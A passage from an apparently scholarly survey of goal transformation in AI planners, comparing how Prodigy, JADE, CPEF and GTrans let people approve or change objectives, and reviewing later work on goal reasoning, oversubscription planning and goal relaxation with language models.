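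## How people accepted, refused or made the changes

A planner cannot tell from its hierarchies whether half a bridge is useful, but the person who asked for the bridge usually can, so it matters whether that person sees a change before anyone acts on it. In the 1998 work, Prodigy changed its goals on its own, while in JADE it only made suggestions. Users of the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF), an air-campaign planner of the same period, could steer it with advice. A later system, GTrans, let users change the goals themselves.

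| System | What could change | Who proposed a change | Who decided | What the system kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prodigy alone, 1998 | goals | Prodigy | Prodigy | the new goal and a plan for it |
| JADE, 2001 | forces and places | the Suggestions server | the user | lists of new, accepted, rejected and ignored suggestions |
| CPEF, 1998 | missions and methods | the user or a monitor | the user, or rules that designers wrote in advance | the advice behind the plan |
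| GTrans, 2005 | goals | the user | the user | the goals as the user left them |

Apparently none of the four had a program propose a new objective and wait for a person to approve it.

### No approval step in Prodigy

Cox and Veloso described no step in the 1998 planner for a person to approve a goal change. Apparently, a person could object only after the plan was finished, and only if they noticed that the goal had changed.

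It could be hard to tell from a plan that its goal had been weakened. At the river with three crossings, the plan for `obstructed river-1` sends one flight of aircraft to each crossing, and a plan for `impassable river-1` sends more aircraft to the same crossings. An officer who skims the weaker plan might well assume that it makes the river impassable. Printing the old goal next to the new one would prevent this mistake with very little effort, but the planner would have to store the old goal, which the transformation itself does not require.

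The lack of a step for a person to approve each change matters little in an experiment. Cox and Veloso wanted to know whether a planner could select a suitable change, and having a person vet each one would have made it harder to tell how much the planner had contributed. An operational version would need such a step, and a yes-or-no question would not be enough. Refusing a change leaves the original goal in place, which the planner still cannot achieve, so it has to offer something else.

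For example, the planner might propose closing the river to heavy vehicles only, and the commander might refuse because 1,500 light vehicles could still reach the town. If the planner received that reason in a form it could use, it could go straight to leaving only the smallest crossing open. With only a "no", it can only try the next change on its list, which might be to close the second river, and that would protect the town even less.

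### The suggestions window in JADE

JADE left every decision to the user. Its Suggestions window showed advice under "New", next to the headings "Accepted", "Rejected" and "Ignored". A caption read "Drag/drop them on a folder to execute".

Mulvehill and colleagues describe only one effect of accepting a suggestion, which was a search for the suggested force among the modules JADE had already retrieved.

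Users said that the attribute-value pairs on a force module helped them understand what it contained, but they did not make the best use of those pairs when they searched. The developers therefore linked accepting a suggestion to searching, so that a user who accepted one got the search without having to write a query. Users reported liking this. It is the clearest success that the developers report for the suggestions, but it concerns searching and does not show that Prodigy's advice led to better plans.

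Mulvehill and colleagues do not explain how "rejected" differed from "ignored". Presumably users rejected advice that was wrong and ignored advice that was harmless but not worth acting on. A program that learned from its users could use this distinction, but the developers do not describe any such learning or any place for users to enter a reason.

An officer might reject the prompt to find a force module for temporary bridges because an ally has promised to bring some. If the ally withdraws, a colleague who looks at the list will see that somebody rejected the suggestion, but not why. By contrast, when Prodigy/Analogy abandoned an option it had tried, it stored the cause of the failure.

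JADE's users approved forces and places, not changes of objective, and its connection to other software had a similar limit. At Pacific Command, JADE could read goals, orders, lists of forces and deployment plans from a shared server that held information on the whole campaign, but it could write only deployment plans to that server. An officer who decided that the mission could do without temporary bridges could leave them out of the deployment, but could not use this connection to change the goal that everyone else saw.

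This fits the way military staffs divide their work. Deployment planners work out how to get forces to where a commander wants them, but they don't usually decide what the forces are for. So a list of weaker objectives in JADE's window would probably have presented the choice to the wrong people.

### JADE in exercises and demonstrations

Pacific Command had helped the developers build JADE's largest collection of past plans, which covered operations other than war. JADE became one of the command's tools under a programme called Adaptive Courses of Action (ACOA), which aimed to let staffs in different places plan together and to halve crisis planning time. Another tool, WebPlanner, supplied the mission's tasks and preferred forces, and the user then built the deployment plan in JADE.

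Mulvehill and colleagues report several occasions on which people outside the development team saw or used the system:

| Occasion | Use of JADE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Southern Command, 1999 | the developers demonstrated it | the deployment planner there was mainly interested in reports on finished TPFDDs |
| Tempo Brave, a Pacific Command exercise, December 1999 | a trained operator edited a deployment plan when other tools aboard a Navy ship had a problem | Pacific Command imported the result into the standard military system |
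| Demonstrations with other software agents, June 2000 and February 2001 | JADE received guidance and reports about a hurricane region, and passed a TPFDD to a transport planning system | the developers counted both as successful |
| JEFX 2000, the Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment | a military operator used it in a crisis scenario | the evaluators confirmed six capabilities but were undecided about its value to users |
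| ACOA demonstration to a force planning group, December 2000 | three computers represented many planners working together | the members who attended received it well |

Tempo Brave comes closest here to an unplanned test. JADE worked when something else had failed, and the standard system could read its output. There is no mention of whether the operator looked at any suggestions, and the operator could have edited an existing plan without them.

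JEFX 2000 was more systematic. JADE passed its assessments in three preparatory rounds before the main experiment. The developers trained the operator, who suggested many improvements, some of which they made in time for the experiment. The developers also assembled force modules for the scenario beforehand. The coordinators provided past TPFDDs and an experienced planner, but nobody supplied the unit readiness data that the developers had said they needed for a full demonstration.

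With this much preparation, the experiment was a fair test of what JADE could do, but a weaker test of how a hurried staff would manage in a crisis for which nobody had assembled suitable modules.

Two of the six capabilities are somewhat relevant to changes of objective. Users could link force modules to the objectives in a commander's guidance, and they could use that guidance to plan and revise the deployment. If a commander dropped one objective, a user could in principle find the forces that served it and remove them from the deployment. The commander would still have made the change outside JADE. The published results do not include how many suggestions the operator accepted, rejected or ignored, although JADE sorted them into those lists.

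Feedback from the Tempo Brave exercise led the developers to support finer detail in force requirements. After the JEFX experiment, they concluded that JADE mainly needed better low-level editing, which they had originally left out because other tools already did it. Perhaps planners in the middle of an exercise would rather correct an entry where they find it than switch to another program.

Users also found the setup screen for JADE's powerful search tool too complicated. They were more comfortable with the one in JET, an editing tool that came with the standard military system. The developers gave JADE views that resembled JET and two other familiar tools, but left a simpler search screen for future work.

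The advice must also have been less useful because users were puzzled about reusing old plans. Someone who does not see why a module from Sri Lanka might help in Honduras has little reason to accept a suggestion to look for it.

Pacific Command regarded JADE's move into ACOA as a success and planned to use it again in a 2001 exercise, Ulchi Focus. Planning to use it in an exercise is stronger evidence of acceptance than praise at a demonstration, because an exercise takes up staff time. However, JADE still had to comply with the Defense Department's common software standards before the military could fully adopt it. All of these reactions, including the evaluators' ratings, come from a report by JADE's builders. The report lists nine groups that had received the software since 1999, including three at BBN, which built it, and the laboratory that supervised the contract.

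### Changed guidance in CPEF

SRI International began CPEF in April 1997 as a three-year project for DARPA, but the agency ended the wider programme in December 1998. *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000) describes what SRI had built by then and what it still had to do. The Joint Forces Air Component Commander (JFACC) is the officer in charge of an air campaign.

A CPEF user stated an objective, such as air superiority over a region, and could add advice on how to achieve it. Strategic advice recommended an approach or particular forces, while a plan sketch named tasks the plan had to include. Myers compares this to planning a trip. A typical planning system might accept the destinations, dates and total cost, but most travellers also have opinions about airlines and hotels.

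CPEF broke the objective down, level by level, into missions. A finished plan had several thousand elements on up to 25 levels and took less than a minute to generate. Nobody could approve that many elements one by one, as a JADE user could with six suggestions. Advice let the user accept or refuse a whole approach and leave the details to the planner.

Originally, the planner had to generate the entire plan again whenever the advice changed. A user who objected to one part might get back a plan without other parts that they had already approved. SRI solved this with "incremental advice change". When the user added or removed a piece of advice, the planner made the smallest set of modifications that would put the change into effect. SRI then extended the method to plans already under way.

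In the middle of a campaign in one demonstration run, an intelligence report indicated that the enemy might have surface-to-air missiles in an important sector. The commander decided to attack the command and communications facilities that would support them, and CPEF added the new missions to the current plan. In another part of the run, so many attacks on missile sites failed that CPEF started a repair. The user could then advise it to plan another attack on the sites or to change the campaign so that aircraft did not have to enter the sector.

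These were plan transformations, because the campaign's goal was still air superiority. The commander had changed the means of achieving it, although the crews ordered to attack the communications facilities would seem to have a new objective.

CPEF also let a commander refuse a result that the software counted as a success. For example, every mission to open a gap in the enemy's air defences might succeed, but the commander might not trust the gap enough to send more aircraft through it. The commander could then declare the breach a failure and mark the part of the plan to replace.

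Myers gives two possible reasons for such a judgement. The planner's description of the world may be too crude, or the commander may be cautious. A cautious commander disagrees with the planner's goal, which was to open a gap, and wants a gap with a high guarantee of safety. Replacing the missions without changing the goal could produce another plan that falls short for the same reason.

CPEF repaired a plan by removing everything below the point of failure and looking for another way to do the task at that point. If it found none, it moved up to the larger task and tried again. At the river, if a mission against crossing C failed and had no replacement, CPEF would move up to the task of closing C, then to the objective of closing the river, replacing more of the plan at each level. It stopped when a replacement succeeded. The procedure had no step for a top-level objective with no workable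 plan, which is where a goal transformation would have to start.

CPEF could not have detected the shortage of aircraft at the river in any case. SRI had written its description of air campaigns for a larger system in which a separate scheduling program handled detailed resource requirements, so it had deliberately left them out. Myers proposed adding rough estimates so that the planner could at least check whether a plan was feasible.

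Some changes did not go to the user. When a monitor detected that an assumption behind the plan no longer held, CPEF followed a rule that its designers had written for that kind of fact. The rule could alert the user, repair the plan or start a standard procedure. Using such rules is a sensible compromise for a plan with thousands of elements, but the designers have to judge in advance which facts a commander will care about. For example, a target's closeness to a border might be routine in one campaign and highly sensitive politically in another.

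A commander can also have good reason to refuse a better plan. Myers gives the example of someone who knows the current plan is no longer the best option but keeps it because forces have already deployed to carry it out. Research on plan repair had mostly ignored the disruption of switching plans at that stage, and CPEF did not yet take it into account. An officer who kept turning down its improvements might therefore have had a better grasp of the situation than its plans reflected.

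CPEF's own plans included the advice that had influenced them. Other tools in the programme shared plans through a central server, but when SRI translated CPEF's plans into the server's format, the result left out the advice, the planner's choices of method and the alternatives it could have used. A colleague who opened the shared copy would have seen which missions to fly, but not that a commander had insisted on a particular approach, and might therefore have replaced that approach.

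The server was also slow. Storing a plan took nearly 15 minutes, so the team loaded its plans in advance for the main demonstration in 1998. In a real campaign, a commander could have changed the guidance and had a new plan within about a minute, but everyone else would have kept reading the old plan while the server stored the new one.

SRI tested CPEF in demonstrations with fictional campaigns, using a simulator that Myers describes as "zero-fidelity". SRI had also intended to measure how quickly and effectively different kinds of repair worked, but the programme ended first. Most of the work on user guidance was due in the final year. This guidance would have let a commander give instructions such as "Delay all missions in Schanjok sector by 24 hours", or ask for three ways to breach the enemy's air defences, with different trade-offs between risk and resources.

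The demonstrations show that a planner could take in changed guidance without starting again. It remained unclear whether commanders would have found the guidance easy to give or liked the resulting plans.

### Moving goals by hand in GTrans

In GTrans, users could change the objectives themselves. They set up goals on a visual display of the domain, assigned resources to particular goals, and shifted goals along a dimension when conditions changed. They could also change the structure of earlier plans. Cox and Zhang presented this approach in a 2005 conference paper, *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, and returned to it in a 2007 article.

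At the river, a user with four flights might start by destroying crossings A and B and lowering the goal for C, so that C is closed only to heavy vehicles. The user might then remember that the purpose, which the automatic planner had no record of, is to keep most of the column out of the town. The user would then raise the goal for C again and drop the goal for B, the smallest crossing.

People also have an advantage when there are many goals, because if they know the purpose they can immediately dismiss most of the possible combinations. People are likely to be worse at judging whether a combination is feasible, so they need the planner to check it.

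The drawback is that the user may not record the purpose. A colleague who takes over the river problem finds goals for A and C but none for B. Unless the user has left a note, the colleague cannot tell whether the user left B out deliberately or by mistake, and may send aircraft there as soon as another flight becomes available.

Cox and Zhang reported in 2007 that many users did better this way than with an interface that presented planning as search. The 2005 paper stated the result in almost the same words, so the two papers probably don't confirm it independently. Neither abstract gives the number of users or the size of the difference, and "many" does not rule out users who did no better or did worse.

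The comparison also seems to combine two differences, either of which could have improved performance. People in the goal-manipulation condition saw a different display of the problem, and they could change their goals. If the scoring gave credit for weaker goals, as it did in Cox's later experiment with towers of blocks, people who could weaken their goals had an advantage from the start. Adding a group with the same display but fixed goals would separate the two effects.

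Because users made the changes themselves, the result does not show whether they would have accepted the same changes from a program. They might have welcomed a good compromise they had not thought of, or distrusted one they would have chosen on their own. An experimenter could test this by recording the changes one group makes and offering them to another group as the program's suggestions.

The person using the planner may also not be the person who set the goal. Participants in an experiment can reasonably assume they may change the goals, but a staff officer usually cannot. With an interface like this, an officer short of aircraft could lower a commander's goal of 80 hospital beds to 50, and the planner would then find a complete plan for the new goal. JADE's users could leave forces out of a deployment, but the original goal would have stayed on the shared server for others to see.

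### Putting a change to the person who set the objective

It would be safer for the program to work out a few changes, make a plan for each, and send them to whoever issued the objective. The commander on Kauai might be told that there are not enough aircraft to have 80 beds ready by Friday, but that the staff can either have 50 ready by Friday and stop there, or have 50 ready by Friday and the other 30 by Monday. The commander could answer in a few seconds without knowing anything about predicates or search.

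The message has to state the original objective as well as the alternatives. Otherwise, the commander might approve 50 beds without remembering the request for 80. The program should also store the answer with the reason for it. Then, if the commander accepts 50 beds because a hospital ship is coming and the ship turns back, the staff will know to raise the question again.

A commander who had to approve every change might receive dozens of requests and start approving them without reading them. Staff could handle ordinary plan changes, such as a different aircraft for the same load. The planner would then have to distinguish a change of means from a change of objective, and it could do so only as well as the people who entered the goals had. If someone had entered "airlift" as a top-level goal when it was only the usual means of transport, the commander would get a request every time the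 plan used a ship instead.

CPEF could keep executing the unaffected parts of a plan while it repaired the rest, and a planner could do much the same while a commander considers a change of objective. For example, both options for Kauai begin with 50 beds by Friday, so the staff can load those right away.

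## What later research on changing goals kept and disputed

Michael Cox kept developing the 1998 work on goal transformations with new co-authors, and most of its documented influence came through this later research. Other researchers usually cited the 1998 work for narrower points, and some of the most similar modern work does not cite it.

### From one planner to several

*A Distributed Planning Approach Using Multiagent Goal Transformations* (Cox, Elahi and Cleereman, 2003) used goal changes to coordinate several planning programs, or agents, with different abilities. It defined a multiagent goal transformation as a directed change that agents make to their goals when they lack resources or capabilities. The agents used these changes to divide up the work, then joined their partial plans end to end without a central coordinating program.

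Their examples came from freight transport, but a made-up one set on Kauai shows how this might work. An air planner receives the goal `at medicine hospital`, but none of its operators can move anything by road. It changes its own goal to `at medicine airfield` and passes the original goal to a truck planner, which starts from the airfield. The combined plan is to fly the medicine to the airfield and then drive it to the hospital.

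Cox and Veloso had focused on shortages of resources, whereas this air planner may have plenty of aircraft and still be unable to reach the hospital. After the change, the hospital still gets its medicine if both planners succeed. If the truck planner fails, the medicine will stay at the airfield, even though the air planner will register its own part as a success. Cox and colleagues described their research as preliminary.

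The GTrans interface, which Cox and Zhang tested with users, applied the idea differently by letting people change the goals themselves. Cox returned to automatic changes in two papers with other co-authors, in 2016 and 2017. Both cite the 1998 paper for the idea of moving a goal through a space of related goals, and the 2016 paper repeats the taxonomy. The two papers add a formal notation and build goal changes into MIDCA, a general design for an agent that perceives, plans and acts. In the 2017 paper, changing a goal is one of six operations, along with formulating, selecting, monitoring, delegating and achieving goals.

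The two papers also compare two places to implement a goal change. A designer can write it into the planner's own rules, which is fast at run time but requires more knowledge in advance. Or a separate layer can monitor the planner and give it an easier goal when it produces no plan. This is slower because the planner must first fail or issue a warning, but it works with any planner.

### How goal reasoning describes its origins

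By 2013, research on agents that form, choose and change their own goals was called goal reasoning. In *Goal Reasoning*, a collection of workshop papers, Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) traced the field's meetings to workshops in 2010 and 2012. They wrote that researchers on planning, robots, computer games and models of the mind had already studied the topic, but that it had no mature application yet.

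A survey in the collection by Vattam, Klenk and colleagues cites both 1998 papers on Prodigy. It credits them with goals that cover a set of objects before the planner knows all of them, as with the river crossings. It also describes the monitors in the second paper as triggers for goal change, which is generous because they triggered changes to plans and subgoals, not to top-level goals.

Fritz and McIlraith, who cited the work from outside, were more critical. They noted that the 1998 monitoring method was specific to Prodigy, whereas their own method suited many planners. They left goal changes for future work.

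Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, an article with the same main title as the collection, gave a fuller account of what had inspired his group. It names three main lines of research:

- Planning research had already let people add goals while an agent was running, or let the planner choose among conflicting goals.
- Cognitive architectures, which are general designs for an intelligent agent, had long included ways to handle goals. Soar, for example, created a new subgoal whenever it got stuck.
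- Research on agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions had studied types of goals and how an agent adopts, suspends and drops them.

Aha credits Cox's 2007 agent, which combined planning, acting and generating goals, as a direct inspiration. He also uses Cox's later formal model of goal change. But his review of the field's inspirations does not mention the 1998 paper, so that paper seems to have influenced his group at most indirectly.

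The group's best-known model is goal-driven autonomy. An agent compares what it observes with what it expected from its plan, tries to explain any difference, forms a new goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue. In one Navy simulation, a ship carrying cargo runs into a severe storm and gains the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. Prodigy's transformations usually replaced a goal with a similar one that it had the resources to achieve. A goal hierarchy would not lead from delivering cargo to rescuing people, because rescue is not a weaker form of delivery.

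Aha considered goal reasoning most relevant when a human operator is not always available. An underwater vehicle, for instance, can be out of contact for weeks. In JADE, by contrast, a user was present to decide on every suggestion.

In a paper in the 2013 collection, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated driver that skids on ice. The driver suspends its goal of following the route, makes safety its main goal until it regains control, and then plans a new route. The researchers say they based their model heavily on Roger Schank's work on learning from failed expectations and on research into goals to learn. The model does not descend from ForMAT and Prodigy, although it also deals with changing goals and two of the researchers were from BBN, which built JADE.

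### Planning without a separate goal reasoner

The strongest objection to this field is that a good enough planner makes a separate system for changing goals unnecessary. Paredes and Ruml (2017) made an early version of this objection in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, using a simulated harvester that collects food. The harvester earns 50 points for each delivery, loses 1 for each move, and loses 10 for meeting an enemy. In one run, it was heading for food at position 7 when it found some at position 4 and took that back to base instead. The program had only recalculated which action would earn the most points, though an observer might say that the harvester had changed its goal.

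McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, developed the objection with a Navy ship that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. The planner has no goal to patrol, search or attack. It has one permanent aim, to minimize total cost, and five costs that tell it what to avoid:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Navy ship moves one space | 1 |
| A submarine damages the Navy ship | 10 |
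| A submarine destroys the Navy ship | 40 |
| A submarine damages a cargo ship | 20 |
| A submarine destroys a cargo ship | 80 |

The planner uses a method called hindsight optimization. Before each move, it generates 30 possible worlds that fit its observations, with submarines in different places. For each possible move, it plans five steps further in each world, treating the submarines' locations as known. It then picks the move with the lowest average cost.

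The ship began to patrol, although nobody had programmed it to. In one run, the planner assumed there were no submarines, so the ship stayed still to save the cost of moving. When submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, the ship changed its behaviour. Over 200 random worlds, the planner had lower average costs than ships that stood still, moved at random, followed a fixed patrol or went to the aid of cargo ships after an attack. Only a version of the planner that could see every submarine had lower average costs.

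McKenney and Ruml also criticized the evidence for goal-driven autonomy. Its supporters had shown that their agent performed worse without its goal-reasoning component, but this does not prove that the component is better than the alternatives. An engine also stops working without its carburettor, whether or not fuel injection would be better. The same criticism applies to the comparisons in which Cox's planner outperformed a planner with fixed goals.

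However, the 2023 experiment has a similar gap. McKenney and Ruml wrote that their approach works as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they did not test a goal-driven agent. The fixed patrol and the reactive ship resemble the weaker planners that the earlier researchers used as baselines. The test also used a grid of only seven by seven squares. Even there, with up to five moves available at each step, the planner may have to consider almost 470,000 sequences before making one move, although it can skip many of them. A campaign plan with thousands of elements would need a much more selective search.

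Neither paper cites the 1998 work, and both direct their argument at goal-driven autonomy. The argument still applies to Prodigy, because a planner that assigned a cost to each outcome at the river would not have to weaken its goal first.

### Choosing the goals worth pursuing

Oversubscription planning is a less radical alternative, because it keeps the goals separate. It applies when a planner has more goals than it can achieve. Each goal has a value, and the planner looks for the most valuable set its resources allow.

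Suppose that six flights are available for Kauai and that there are three goals:

| Goal | Flights needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a full medical unit | 4 | 10 |
| Supply clean water | 3 | 7 |
| Reopen the main road | 3 | 6 |

The full medical unit is the most valuable single goal, but it uses four of the six flights and leaves too few for either of the other goals. Clean water and the road together use all six flights and are worth 13, so the planner chooses them. A simpler program that started with the most valuable goal would choose the medical unit and get a total value of only 10.

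The number of flights a set of goals needs also depends on the plan. If the medical unit and the water equipment could share one aircraft, the two goals would need six flights instead of seven. They would then be worth 17 together and become the best choice. A program that chose its goals before planning, using the number of flights each needs alone, would miss this. *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* makes the same general point, that selecting goals and planning for them depend on each other.

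An oversubscription planner can also achieve much of what Prodigy achieved by weakening a goal. If someone lists a small medical unit as an alternative to the full one, and it needs three flights and has a value of 8, then the small unit and clean water together use six flights and are worth 15, which is more than 13. The planner has in effect replaced the full medical unit with a smaller one, but only because someone thought of the smaller unit and gave it a value.

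### Who supplies the alternatives and their values

A possible reply to the objection is that a planner that appears to choose its own goals still depends on people to supply the alternatives and say how much each is worth.

For oversubscription planning, the reply is correct on both points, and the values assigned to goals can determine which ones the planner chooses. If the small medical unit were worth 5 instead of 8, it and clean water would total only 12, and the planner would go back to choosing water and the road. The small unit is included if its value is above 6. Whoever enters that value is deciding whether Kauai gets doctors, possibly without knowing which other goals will compete for the flights.

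The reply is only half right about McKenney and Ruml's planner. They set the costs by hand, and made cargo ships twice as costly to lose as the Navy ship because they considered them more valuable. But nobody had to list patrolling as an alternative goal. The planner found it by searching through possible actions, which is an advantage over a system that can only choose from a list.

The river example shows how much still depends on the costs. Suppose the aim is to keep vehicles out of the town for a week, and each light vehicle that arrives costs 1 point and each heavy one costs *h*. With four flights, the planner can destroy crossings A and C and leave B open, or close all three crossings to heavy vehicles. If B stays open, up to 700 vehicles can cross in the week, and in the worst case all 500 heavy ones go first. If the planner stops only heavy vehicles, all 1,500 light ones get through.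 It should therefore leave B open if

500*h* + 200 < 1,500

which means that *h* must be less than 2.6. At *h* = 2, leaving B open costs 1,200 points and is the better choice. At *h* = 3, it costs 1,700, and the planner should stop the heavy vehicles instead. Nobody has to write down either response as a goal, but someone has to decide whether a heavy vehicle is two or three times as bad as a light one.

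Prodigy also depends on people in this way, because its designers had to supply the hierarchies and preconditions. A hierarchy requires less precise information than a set of costs, but at the river it was not enough to identify the right response. The reply therefore shows that people still have to make the difficult judgements under either approach. It does not show that transforming goals is better than minimizing costs.

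Explicit goals also let an officer review changes to them, an advantage the 2023 experiment did not test. The officer can see that the goal has changed from an impassable river to one closed to heavy vehicles, and can refuse the change. A planner that minimizes cost has the same goal before and after the shortage, so it has no goal change to report and would need another way to show the officer what the plan no longer achieves.

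In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues conceded that part of the trouble was that researchers in the field could not yet say precisely which problems call for a change of goal instead of a new plan. Even ordinary planners create and select subgoals, so generating goals does not by itself set goal reasoning apart. They proposed a formal distinction between closed problems, where the goal stays fixed, and open ones, where it can change during execution.

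Their main example is an adventure game in which the player picks up objects, opens doors and completes quests. The world is predictable and changes only when the player acts, but the player's goal changes as the story develops. The example separates changing goals from uncertainty, which most earlier research had combined. It clarifies what kind of problem the field studies, but does not show that a planner with suitable costs would do worse on that problem.

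### Asking a language model for weaker goals

Recent systems no longer need designers to list every alternative. Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning*, had a language model propose new goals for a household robot and used a conventional planner to check them. Their system, ContextMatters, works roughly as follows:

1. The language model turns a request and a description of the rooms into a planning problem.
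2. The planner looks for a plan. If it finds none, another program checks the problem for errors, and the language model corrects it without changing the goal.
3. If the planner finds a plan, the system checks that the objects in it actually exist in the rooms.
4. If there is still no usable plan, the language model looks for substitute objects, then removes the least important restrictions from the goal. The process starts again with the new goal.

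Musumeci and colleagues define a relaxed goal as one satisfied by every state that satisfies the original goal. Their types of relaxation closely resemble the 1998 taxonomy, as the table shows. The examples for cups and support are theirs, and the others are made up.

| Relaxation | Example | Closest earlier term |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one of several conditions | bring the fruit but not the coffee | retraction |
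| Replace a named object with a type | any cup instead of `cup_3` | abstraction |
| Use a more general predicate | `supported_by` instead of `on` | generalization |
| Widen a numerical limit | at least two snacks instead of three | erosion |
| Allow alternatives | coffee or juice | no exact equivalent |

Despite this resemblance, the paper does not cite the 1998 work on goal transformations. It does cite a 1998 technical report that Veloso co-wrote, but that report defines PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because anyone thinking carefully about how to weaken a logical condition might arrive at a similar list.

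On 141 tasks, ContextMatters found a usable plan 92 per cent of the time when it could relax goals and 67 per cent when it could not. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts rather than weaker goals. Musumeci and colleagues acknowledge that each relaxation also gives the language model another chance to correct mistakes in its description of the problem. A fairer comparison would give the version with fixed goals the same number of attempts.

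The success rate also does not measure whether the person making the request would accept the new goal. In one test, a real robot was asked to bring four snacks for children to a table, but only three were available. The system substituted a can of cola for the fourth. This is not a relaxation by the formal definition, because bringing four snacks would not satisfy a goal that requires the cola. The substitution depends on the language model's judgement that cola is acceptable, and a parent might disagree.

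A language model can draw on general knowledge that Prodigy's hierarchies lacked, so it can infer that wine is unsuitable for children without a designer writing a rule. But someone still has to mention that a particular child is not allowed cola.

### Comparing goals close to the original

In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) surveyed planners that can change parts of the problem they are given, including its goals. They wrote that the main limitation of oversubscription planning is the need to specify the allowed goals in advance. They also observed that the goal-driven autonomy studies they reviewed did not explicitly evaluate several alternative goals.

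Their own earlier method, from 2023, generates candidate goals near the original one during execution. It compares the candidates by their distance from the original goal, their fit with the actions already taken, and the cost of the plan to reach them. The user can weight each criterion differently.

The survey's example is a truck that has used more fuel than expected while delivering two packages. It could deliver only one, or leave both at an intermediate location, D. With made-up scores, where lower is better, the comparison might look like this:

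| Candidate goal | Distance from original goal | Poor fit with past actions | Plan cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one package | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Leave both packages at D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

With equal weights, the truck should deliver one package. If distance from the original goal counts double, the totals become 13 and 12, and the truck should leave both packages at D. Neither goal had to be listed beforehand, and three weights replace a separate value for every possible goal.

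Including past actions usefully extends the resource test in Cox's later formal version of goal transformation. At the river, it could favour a new goal that benefits from the aircraft having already destroyed some bridges. But a small distance does not guarantee a useful result, because D might be close to both destinations and still be a place where nobody can collect the packages.

Veloso co-wrote both the 1998 paper on goal transformations and the 2026 survey, but the survey does not cite the earlier paper. Its discussion of changing goals refers instead to research on goal-driven autonomy, oversubscription and generating new goals. Veloso may have carried some of the 1998 paper's ideas forward, but shared authorship does not establish this.

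Pozanco and colleagues found that most current methods still cannot compare different kinds of change, such as adding an action and modifying a goal. For the truck, the choice could be between adding a road that shortens the trip and delivering only one package. The researchers recommended having the planner itself determine which change would give the better result.
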